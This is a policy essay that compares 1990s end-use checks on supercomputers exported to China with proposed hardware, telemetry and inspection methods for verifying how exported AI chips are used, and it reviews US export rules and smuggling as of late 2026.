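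Advance notice may have been more useful than the visits. GAO found that nine of the sales to which agencies objected were to buyers who had already received fast computers without a licence, four of them in China. The agencies feared that computers for Chinese telecommunications companies and universities would be used for military work. Commerce said the nine amounted to only 2.61 percent of earlier sales made without a licence, but GAO answered that they showed the new process could identify suspect buyers. Officials had identified these buyers by who they were, without knowing how they had used the computers they already had.

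No one established how much misuse there had been in China, either. The Select Committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but wrote that, without a system for verifying end use, the United States could not determine how Chinese organisations used a particular computer. Its judgement must therefore have drawn on intelligence or on inference from China's needs, and it is not a measure of how often buyers of American machines broke their promises.

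### Proposals for monitoring without a visitor

The Select Committee reviewed several technical safeguards that American developers had been working on in 1994. These would have collected evidence continuously, and some of them dealt with use as well as location:

- a version of the Unix operating system that ran only approved programs
- a sealed recorder, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, that kept a permanent record of the computer's activity
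- an operating system that stopped working unless the manufacturer updated it at fixed times
- software that searched large activity logs for the few entries worth an inspector's attention

A sealed recorder would have addressed the main shortcoming of a visit by letting an inspector examine months of activity in a day. The updates would have let the manufacturer disable a computer whose owner refused inspection. But nobody had shown that any of these devices was cheap, sensitive enough to catch most illegal activity and hard for a determined owner to defeat. The committee reported pessimism that they would be widely adopted soon, though it thought the log-searching software was promising.

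It also described a 1996 proposal by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to attach electronic tags to exported equipment. A tag could combine satellite positioning with a radio link and report the equipment's location at any time. Tags would have solved the problem of the six-month limit, and some might also have reported what a machine was doing. RAND warned that every seller would have to take part, because buyers would otherwise choose equipment without tags.

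### After 1999

The executive branch kept raising the speed above which exporters needed a licence, but the duty to visit still started at 2,000 MTOPS. From January 2000 even a military buyer in China could get a computer of up to 6,500 MTOPS without a licence. Commerce then had to by law visit a 5,000-MTOPS machine to check that no military user had it, although an exporter could have sold the same machine to the Chinese army without a licence. Exporters still needed a licence if they knew the computer was for work on nuclear weapons or missiles, so a visit could in theory reveal a violation, but few restrictions still applied to most buyers.

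In May 2000 Harold Johnson of GAO repeated the 1999 figures to the Senate and again said that the visits did not verify how the computers were used. The law still required the visits in January 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson wrote that month that some critics considered the requirement and related controls ineffective, and that Congress might consider bills to repeal parts of the 1997 law.

Closer supervision continued for some licensed machines. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM specialist who worked for years on supercomputers at the China Meteorological Administration in Beijing, described one case in an interview with The Next Platform, a computing news site. The export licence for a 1.65-petaflops IBM machine required a US citizen to check its logs, and Christidis did this. Every three months he sorted the log entries by user and program, compiled statistics and wrote a report, which IBM's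 Washington office passed to the US government. US embassy staff and Defense Department officials sometimes visited and asked him what the computers were being used for.

The article contains some impossible figures, including a 21-teraflops computer in 1994, so its dates are unreliable. Christidis's description of his own work is more credible and resembles the quarterly audits on the 1996 list of safeguards. He was better qualified than the visitors GAO described, because he tuned the weather programs himself and would have known roughly how long each one should run. The embassy staff did not have to interpret the computer's records on their own.

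Christidis said that he never saw anything remotely suspicious. He recognised that a weapons program would not be identifiable from its file name, so he had to go through all the entries. But he relied on the kind of log data that Goodman and colleagues had thought too general to identify the problem a program was solving. He also worked for the company that had sold the computer, and no independent review of his reports appears to be public.

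## Whether similar records could show what AI chips are used for

Christidis searched a weather computer's logs for signs of weapons work. A government that licensed AI chips on similar terms would more often look for training, the computation that sets an AI model's parameters (or weights). If a buyer had promised to use its chips only for inference (running a finished model), the records would have to show whether it was also training a new one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring of this kind partly with exports in mind. He thought that if the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for controlled chips, and check compliance, they might prevent or reverse some restrictions.

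The argument for relying on such records has three premises:

- A forbidden training run leaves marks in the records of a chip's activity.
- Inspectors can trust those records.
- Someone can tell the marks of a forbidden run from those of permitted work.

Under the strictest supercomputer safeguard plans, a forbidden job left traces in the usage log and the job profile. These records were fairly trustworthy as long as only the exporter's representatives could alter the operating system. The plans were weakest at recognizing forbidden jobs, because logs and profiles could not show what problem a general-purpose program was solving.

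### The old conditions and their modern counterparts

Most of the 1996 conditions on computation have a close counterpart in current proposals for AI chips.

| 1996 condition | Counterpart for AI chips | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Job profile | Readings of chip utilisation, power and network traffic | Inspectors could have readings every second from every chip |
| Certified program | Signed code | The chip itself can refuse an altered program |
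| Random data samples | Snapshots of a model's weights | The operator has to explain each sample |
| Monthly cap on processor time | Budget of arithmetic operations | Faster software does not stretch the budget |
| Seller's remote audit | Signed telemetry, meaning readings that the chip sends automatically | Inspectors can detect a forged reading if the signing key is secure |

With signed code, an approver examines a program and attaches a cryptographic signature, and the chip runs the program only if the signature matches. Any alteration breaks the match, so a buyer could not gradually turn an approved program into a different one. But the signature proves only that the program is the one the approver examined. The same training program can produce a medical model or a hacking tool depending on the data, much as the blasting program could model a quarry or a warhead depending on the input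 file. Shavit acknowledged that beneficial and criminal training need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

Some of the necessary technology exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some security features built into chips are already common because they protect against hackers. One is secure boot, which checks a machine's own software when it starts. But the paper lists the next step, verifying the customer's program when the customer may have obscured it, as an unsolved research problem.

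Shavit's own proposal was closer to the random data samples of 1996. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that the run described in the transcript had produced the saved weights.

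Supercomputer inspectors had to recognise a weapons calculation in columns of numbers. Shavit's method would remove much of that difficulty because the operator would have to account for every sample, and an unexplained one would be grounds for suspicion. The method works best against large runs. If a forbidden run occupied 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips, a random sample of 50 chips would include at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). For a run on ten chips, that figure falls to about 5 percent.

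In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, published a report on "governable" chips by Onni Aarne and colleagues. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) credits that report with suggesting remote attestation as a way to measure training. A secure module in the hardware would sign a statement about what the chip was running, and an inspector elsewhere could verify the signature. The current US certification for AI-chip sales to China does not include such a scheme and, in CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, requires neither usage logs nor a limit on training.

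### The marks that training leaves

To train a language model, chips process a batch of text (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a passage of text therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as running a model on it. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

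Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip). They recorded nine basic readings once a second, including utilisation, memory use, power and temperature. A statistical classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the model, its data or its code.

Sensors outside the chip can pick up the same activity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models they had not used to fit it. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which is limited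 by memory speed and briefly lowers the power draw.

Supercomputer inspectors had no such physical clue to what a program was for, so the evidence on this point is better for AI chips than it was for the Crays.

Large runs also produce a recognizable pattern in a building's power draw, which rises and falls as the chips training a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and tried to detect it with a meter outside the operator's control. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

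A frontier run lasts for weeks or months, which gives an inspector many chances to detect it. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and his colleagues tried escaped detection for a full day in only 13 percent of simulated runs. In a small experiment on a real chip, that disguise required 93 percent more computation to train the model equally well. But they had no measurements from a real datacentre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

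The meter has to be close to the machines and take at least two readings a second. Inspectors would learn much less from a utility's figures for total consumption. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 H100-type chips draws about 10 megawatts, as do other kinds of facility. The distinctive traffic between the chips stays on the site's internal network. Like the auditors of the 1990s, inspectors would need the buyer to let them, or their equipment, into the building.

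### Whether inspectors could trust the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on readings that software collects from the chip, and an operator who controls that software can falsify the readings. The 1996 list guarded against the same danger by keeping the operating system's source code from the buyer.

Modern chips could replace part of that human control with cryptography. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for their results to hold against a dishonest owner. The monitor must read the chip's counters through a path the owner cannot alter. The hardware must sign the readings so that nobody can substitute old or invented ones. Inspectors must be able to confirm that the monitoring software is the version they approved.

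These would improve on a Cray's log, which had no independent proof of who had written it. However, the necessary tamper-resistant reading paths and monitoring software "do not yet exist", according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Shavit also noted that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023. Many of these lacked the security features his plan needed, and governments might be unable to modify or even find them.

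An inspector's own probe does not rely on the operator's software, but it raises the staffing problem again. Gargiulo and Kulp think such probes would probably need continuous on-site monitoring and protection against tampering. The safeguard plans solved a similar problem by stationing people next to a single machine. Using one probe per chip at a site with 10,000 chips would take much more work, although a single fast meter for the building might be enough to detect a large run.

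Specialists disagree mainly about where governments should use the technology before it is ready. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes allowing larger exports of chips with features such as metering. But he advises against relying on these features in China or Russia because a determined state might defeat them. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about checking chip use in rival states in the long run. They describe six ways of checking, from security features on the chip to interviews and whistleblowers, and argue that each could eventually provide separate evidence. For now, they expect that determined operators could get round the technical methods, which leaves inspectors relying heavily on people, as the safeguard plans did.

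### Telling training from permitted work

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, but it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second periods without training. An inspector would apply the test repeatedly to thousands of chips. At that error rate, a site with 1,000 chips that did only permitted work would produce about 30 false flags every half minute. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated flags and wait for a pattern, which is easier to detect if the forbidden run is long and uses many chips.

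Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy further. Rahman and Tajdari detected 43 to 87 percent of training under the hardest disguises when the classifier had no examples of the one in use. They detected at least 99.6 percent when training used several chips together, though no run used more than eight. Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the four disguises they tested. The fourth was a light form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of data. They detected 48 to 88 percent of those cases, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after adding a rule specifically to detect weight updates. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent.

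Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took an approach much closer to the old job profile. He recorded one chip's current during three declared activities, which were reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. His monitor then flagged anything that differed from those recordings, so he did not have to teach a classifier what training looks like. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods with training, including disguised training. When he hid 188 short episodes of training within ordinary inference, it caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

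This is stronger evidence for profiles than the 1990s produced, since no one then appears to have published a trial. But Kimpson also found that a profile's reliability depends on the recordings used to build it. When he left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice. When the recordings contained training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made and occasionally run some training themselves to check that the alarm still worked. The 1996 list had a similar weakness, because a job profile was useful only if someone had properly certified the program it came from.

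Profiles also suit some buyers better than others. A company that ran two models all year would resemble the weather office, with its few programs and fixed schedule. A cloud provider with hundreds of customers would be more like the research institute, because it would have to declare and record a constantly changing mix of work. Even a stable workload needs recordings from several sessions, since those from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson tested one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip.

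An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip was doing something undeclared. The alarm went off as readily for non-AI test programs, such as one that only multiplied large matrices, as it did for training. It also went off for a training run that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask for an explanation but does not prove a violation. Guards were supposed to treat an odd entry in a Cray's log the same way.

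All these tests become less useful if the licence permits some training. Many buyers would want to fine-tune a model for their own language or industry. An inspector would then have to distinguish permitted from forbidden fine-tuning, which differ in purpose and data but could produce identical electrical signals. In that case, AI monitoring would be no better than the supercomputer records.

Reinforcement learning also blurs the boundary between training and inference. In this form of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, another program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training but not reinforcement learning, so their 97 percent figure does not measure how well a probe would recognise it.

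Inference also matters, because developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate and that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments focused on training because "for a time, training compute was where capability was made". If that time is ending, a monitor could correctly report that a site had done no training while its owner used the chips for something the exporting government would have refused to license.

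Examining the code and data would settle more of these cases, but customers have good reasons to keep both secret. Supercomputer inspectors faced the same problem with an oil company's survey data. Shavit proposed giving inspectors hashes, short codes that identify a file without revealing its contents, and carrying out the checks in a secure setting. O'Gara and colleagues describe confidential computing, which lets customers prove particular facts about a job while keeping the rest hidden. Both methods work best for facts that software can test, such as the size of a run or whether the declared data produced the model. It is much harder to prove that way whether the model is meant for a hospital or an army.

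### A budget for computation

A compute budget for AI chips would work like the monthly cap on a supercomputer's processor time but would count arithmetic operations instead of hours.

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the buyer achieves 40 percent of that on average. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, it performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²¹ operations

| Chips | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
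|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 9.6 months | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 9.6 months |
| 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days |

The last two columns correspond to legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, as Rahman and Tajdari recount. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The buyer with 1,000 chips would need about 19 months to match that, and the buyer with 100,000 would need less than six days. Developers rarely publish totals for their newest models, which probably took many more operations to train.

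The number of chips already strongly limits how much computing a small buyer can do. Even running continuously at full theoretical speed, 1,000 chips would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A budget could lower the limit further and would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector would only have to read a total and confirm that no chips had arrived or left.

But the budget would hardly affect fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The buyer with 1,000 chips could do that in under 20 minutes, using 0.04 percent of its monthly total. Shavit acknowledged that his system would not cover small-scale training, although he accepted that a small or fine-tuned model can cause serious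 harm.

A limit on each site would do little to limit the size of the model a large developer could train. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could all stay at 10²⁵ operations a month and together perform 10²⁶. A single site could reach the same total in less than ten months, since a developer can save a model at the end of one month and continue training it in the next. The cap on a supercomputer could reset every month because its purpose was to leave the buyer few spare hours, and because the safeguard plan generally barred connections to computers elsewhere.

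A regulator would therefore need a record of each model's total operations across all sites and months. A meter on the chip would not be enough, because it would not show whether February's computation continued January's model or started another. Shavit's transcripts could link the two if operators had to declare which weights each run started from. Cloud companies would also have to report in a comparable form. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting a run divided among several companies depends on each company's ability to classify the work on its own chips.

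The regulator would also have to choose what to count. If the budget covered all operations, inspectors could enforce it without knowing what the chips were doing, but a company with many users might exhaust it through inference alone. A budget for training only would not limit inference, but inspectors would again have to distinguish training from inference.

A budget of operations would need to define an operation, because a chip's speed depends on the number format. Kimpson and colleagues give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so the same chip could use up its budget twice as fast in the 8-bit format. The CTP formula adjusted for word length for the same reason. Under the old cap on hours, a better compiler let the buyer do more work in the same time. A budget of operations avoids that problem, but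 better training methods can still produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

Power readings are a poor substitute for a count of a chip's operations. When Kimpson and colleagues measured A100 chips, the energy needed for one 16-bit operation varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending partly on the numbers involved. The same energy use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of arithmetic. The researchers showed that an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41 percent of a chip's capacity from a power meter, and calculated an upper limit of 116 percent. The limit can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format.

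Further checks, such as repeating the declared work on the inspector's own chips, could reduce the upper limit to about 6 percent. But that figure also depends on assumptions about what the hidden work is, and on observing the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet do reliably. If the 41 percent held for all 1,000 chips in the example, the buyer could hide about 10²⁴ operations a month, as many as the table gives for the buyer's entire output. The measurements cover single chips of an older type, so they indicate only the rough size of the error. A more precise count would have to come from the chip itself, and an inspector could not trust it until someone had built counters that the chip's owner could not alter.

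## Whether AI chip buyers would accept supervision, and whether evasion would be caught

Chip records are useful only if inspectors can get to them. Where the supercomputer safeguards worked, officials had few machines to supervise, buyers wanted one badly enough to let outsiders into the computer room, and sellers kept some leverage over buyers after delivery. The US government also had to detect unlicensed purchases, which it did badly. AI chips differ from supercomputers in all four respects, and current rules require much less of the buyer.

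### The rules in December 2026

Until January 2026, American policy was to refuse by default any licence to export chips as fast as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The main requirement is a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

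To qualify for this review, an exporter has to certify that:

- the chips it sends to China and Macau add up to no more than half the processing performance of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States
- the exports will not delay American orders
- an American laboratory with no stake in the sale will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country
- no military or weapons-related user will receive the chips or use them remotely
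- a buyer that rents out computing power will not pass models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless the Bureau agrees

The exporter also describes how the buyer guards the site and screens its customers, and lists any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer would need a new licence to transfer the chips to another company in China, which officials would still refuse by default.

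The laboratory tests the chips' speed, which helps enforce the performance limit but does not show what the buyer does with them. The condition on trained models comes closest to the old concern with what a machine had calculated. But a model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy, and the Bureau did not explain how it would trace the copies. It promised to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but set no schedule of visits.

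The word "supercomputer", which Commerce removed from its rules in 1996, is also back in them. Section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item will go into a supercomputer in China or another restricted country. Lawyers call this an end-use control, though it covers building or running a very fast computer regardless of what the computer calculates. Since January, chips that meet the new conditions have also received case-by-case review under this section. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), officials said in November that the section already applied when a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing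 power.

That statement came with a new rule on rented computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that section 744.24 requires a licence if an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is the full power of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a customer in a third country that trains models for a Chinese company.

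Section 744.24 has one exemption that depends on what the chips compute. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that a Chinese company uses only to recommend products or content to customers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that generates new text or images does not qualify. Officials checking such a claim would have to tell a recommendation system from other work, the kind of judgement that the guards beside a Cray had to make.

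Congress has concentrated on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Members introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on that year's.

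| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Location | User | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January licence conditions | In force | Named buyer and site | Screened customers and listed remote users | No military or weapons work; civilian training allowed |
| Section 744.23 | In force | Restricted countries | Buyer or main remote user | Building or running a supercomputer |
| Section 744.24 | Issued in November | Data centres worldwide | Companies from restricted countries | Exemption for recommendation systems |
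| Chip Security Act | Awaiting a vote | Tracking or inventory | No limit | No limit |

None of these measures stops an approved Chinese internet company from training as large a model as its chips allow.

### Few sites, many chips

In 1985 American firms had sold 44 supercomputers abroad, few enough for American officials to count. Even in 1998, when 191 fast computers went to China in about a year, Chinese rules limited inspections more than the number of computers did.

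AI chips are sold in far greater quantities than the supercomputers were. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, cites an estimate that the January conditions would let Chinese buyers buy just under one million H200s. An inspector who checked one serial number a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to check them all.

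The task is easier than the number of chips suggests, however, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place, with the power supply and cooling to match. A million chips, housed 10,000 to a site, would occupy 100 sites. There are even fewer buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the number of approved Chinese companies at ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

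Supervision would also cost less relative to the price of the hardware. Guarding a Cray around the clock took the equivalent of nearly five full-time staff, for a machine that might have cost $10 million. Five people could guard the door of a hall containing hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. They could not interpret what the chips were doing, but the Cray's guards largely could not interpret its work either.

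The number of chips is a serious obstacle to keeping track of individual servers, though not a great obstacle to supervising large training runs at known sites. If 1,000 chips disappeared from a stock of a million, the loss would be 0.1 percent, yet those chips could fine-tune a large model in minutes.

Rented computing power is also hard to supervise because a customer can spread its work over several accounts. Some specialists whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that, if someone could split a sensitive job across roughly ten clusters, officials would need a threshold ten times lower to catch it. That would lower the November rule's threshold to about 75 chips, which would cover many harmless users. Cloud companies would also have to compare their customers' payments, identities and working patterns. Other specialists in the group replied that a well-chosen threshold would affect few researchers,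 since ordinary projects use a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier run.

The November threshold leaves some margin. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Ten such clusters working together could in theory do it in under six weeks. If the clusters shared work as "linked data centers", officials would count them together, but only after discovering the link.

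Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects to counting chips at all. It argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design, which makes hardware controls less effective. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals. The example supports only the narrower claim that DeepSeek needed less computing power than others had used, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have. A fixed threshold would still become less useful each year, much as the 195 MTOPS threshold did.

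### Companies that want chips and a government that holds back

India accepted a monitor for a weather computer it badly wanted, but later gave up on buying a Cray for a university, when the conditions had become harder to defend and it had a machine of its own. China imported American computers for years while refusing visits. Buyers' willingness to accept supervision depended on how intrusive it was and what alternatives they had.

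Chinese companies and their government want different things when it comes to AI chips. The companies are short of computing power. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The H200 also has better software than Chinese chips and works better in large groups. On this evidence, the companies had no full domestic substitute and would probably have put up with a lot to get it.

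Beijing has been much less eager. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved some imports on condition that companies also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and warned them against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused to accept delivery.

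That month Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason for the halt and had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter. That seems too little to account for the stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of an H200's price. Most of that stock must have been sold in other quarters or remained unsold, unless the number is wrong.

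Critics of conditional sales can point to this as proof that conditions drive buyers away. In the most careful version of the argument, Tang and Tran write that stricter screening and monitoring make a foreign government worry more about espionage and give it a reason to rely on its own chips. Each new layer of screening or monitoring could therefore shorten the time American companies have any influence over Chinese computing.

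However, the episode is weak evidence about whether buyers would accept supervision, because the January conditions did not place Americans in Chinese data centres or require anyone to hand over logs. Beijing had been promoting domestic chips long before it saw the conditions, and might have held back the H200 even if Washington had attached none. Political scrutiny of Nvidia in Washington may also explain part of the halt.

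China has reacted more clearly to features inside the chip. In July 2025, two months after members of Congress proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. China would probably object more to a feature that American law required than to one it only suspected. The regulator may also have wanted a reason to steer companies towards domestic suppliers.

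Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that exporting the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Tang and Tran doubt this because the policy did not seem to slow China's efforts to replace American chips. They expect China to rely on imports only until its own factories can make enough. If they are right, Washington can bargain for supervision only during that shortage, and its bargaining position would weaken every year. Even Tao Burga, who favours conditional exports with safeguards built into the hardware, would not rely on them in China.

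Chinese companies have also been able to rent American chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, whereas four quarters of licensed sales to China at the latest rate would come to only $9.6 billion. The forecast covers every effect of the rules, so it is a rough guide to how much Chinese companies rent. A company that could rent chips in Malaysia without supervision had little reason to accept a monitor in Shanghai. If the November rules hold, companies will have more reason to accept one, though Tang and Tran warn that restricting rental could also increase smuggling.

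The history of CoCom suggests that such alternatives may be hard to close off. The United States could insist on supervision of exported supercomputers partly because Japan, the only other supplier, had agreed to do the same. Chatham House argues that controls by one country leave gaps between jurisdictions, and that Washington's changes of policy have made allies reluctant to depend on the United States. Closer cooperation could close the gaps in Singapore or Brazil, but it could not bind Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese chips and is the supplier Beijing wants Chinese companies to use.

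### What a seller can do after delivery

Because Cray controlled maintenance and spare parts, a buyer that broke its promises could expect its machine to stop working eventually. That threat is much weaker for a data centre with 10,000 chips, because the owner can carry on if a few of them fail.

Nvidia has no comparable hold. Its location software can show which country a chip is in, but the company emphasises that it cannot switch the chip off. According to Tang and Tran, the software appeared in February to work only on the Blackwell generation, which American rules bar from China. The chips Chinese companies could buy legally therefore lacked the feature.

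A seller has some influence over a buyer that expects to buy more, and Nvidia gave up much of that influence in November. A Chinese company that expects no more chips has less to lose by breaking its commitments about the ones it owns. Even a credible threat could not take back a model the company had already trained.

Renting out the chips solves much of this problem. The customer never has the machine, and the cloud company already measures each customer's use for billing. Tang and Tran note that the company can also cut off access at once. Renting is closer to the supervised Cray than any sale of chips is, because the people who control the hardware do not work for the user.

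The November rule relies on that control. If a data centre that bought its chips legally later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, the change counts as a new transfer and requires a licence. Operators already serving such companies had 90 days to get one. An operator that ignores this requirement may lose access to later generations of American chips. That would hurt a company that competes by offering the latest hardware, just as losing spare parts would have hurt a weather office.

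Its legal basis is uncertain, though. WilmerHale cites earlier official guidance that a company that only provides computing power is not exporting anything, so the regulations don't cover it. The government had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which has not become law. A court might ask why it wanted the bill if it already had the power. The remote access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, another of the measures attached to the defence bill, could reduce the uncertainty.

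Maintenance still provides leverage further back in the supply chain, because the large, complex machines that print circuits on silicon need regular attention from their makers. Under the Match Act, the third measure attached to the bill, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have banned servicing outright. Permission that officials can withdraw gives them more to bargain with than a ban. But this leverage affects how many chips China can make, and it would not help anyone find out what a particular data centre was training.

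### Finding sales that nobody licensed

The US government learned from a Russian minister's public announcement that Russian weapons laboratories had bought American computers. Buyers of smuggled AI chips have been less open about their purchases.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that relays NBC News. The charges are unproven, but if they are accurate, the goods in this one scheme were worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest reported quarter and about 350 times as much as IBM's sale to Arzamas-16.

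Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that is detected. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, officials can hardly tell whether enforcement is improving. Chatham House describes smuggling as reportedly widespread and growing, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged routes. Both are among the five countries for which the November rule requires a licence because of the risk of diversion.

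Nvidia might not notice even a large scheme in its own accounts. Its data centre business took in $107.6 billion in a single quarter (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*), so $2.5 billion is about 2 percent of that. The seller has to know who its customers' customers are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China. If true, the case would resemble IBM's, in which the computers reached the laboratory through intermediaries.

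The licensed sales are also in dispute. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks allege that officials approved chips for Chinese organisations with reported military ties, according to Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns*. Tang and Tran explain that such disputes are hard to settle because a buyer can move chips after import or hide behind a shell company, and because Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military research. They call verifying end use inside China "structurally very difficult". The same problem arose in 1996, when nobody could say whether the Chinese Academy of Sciences was a civilian buyer.

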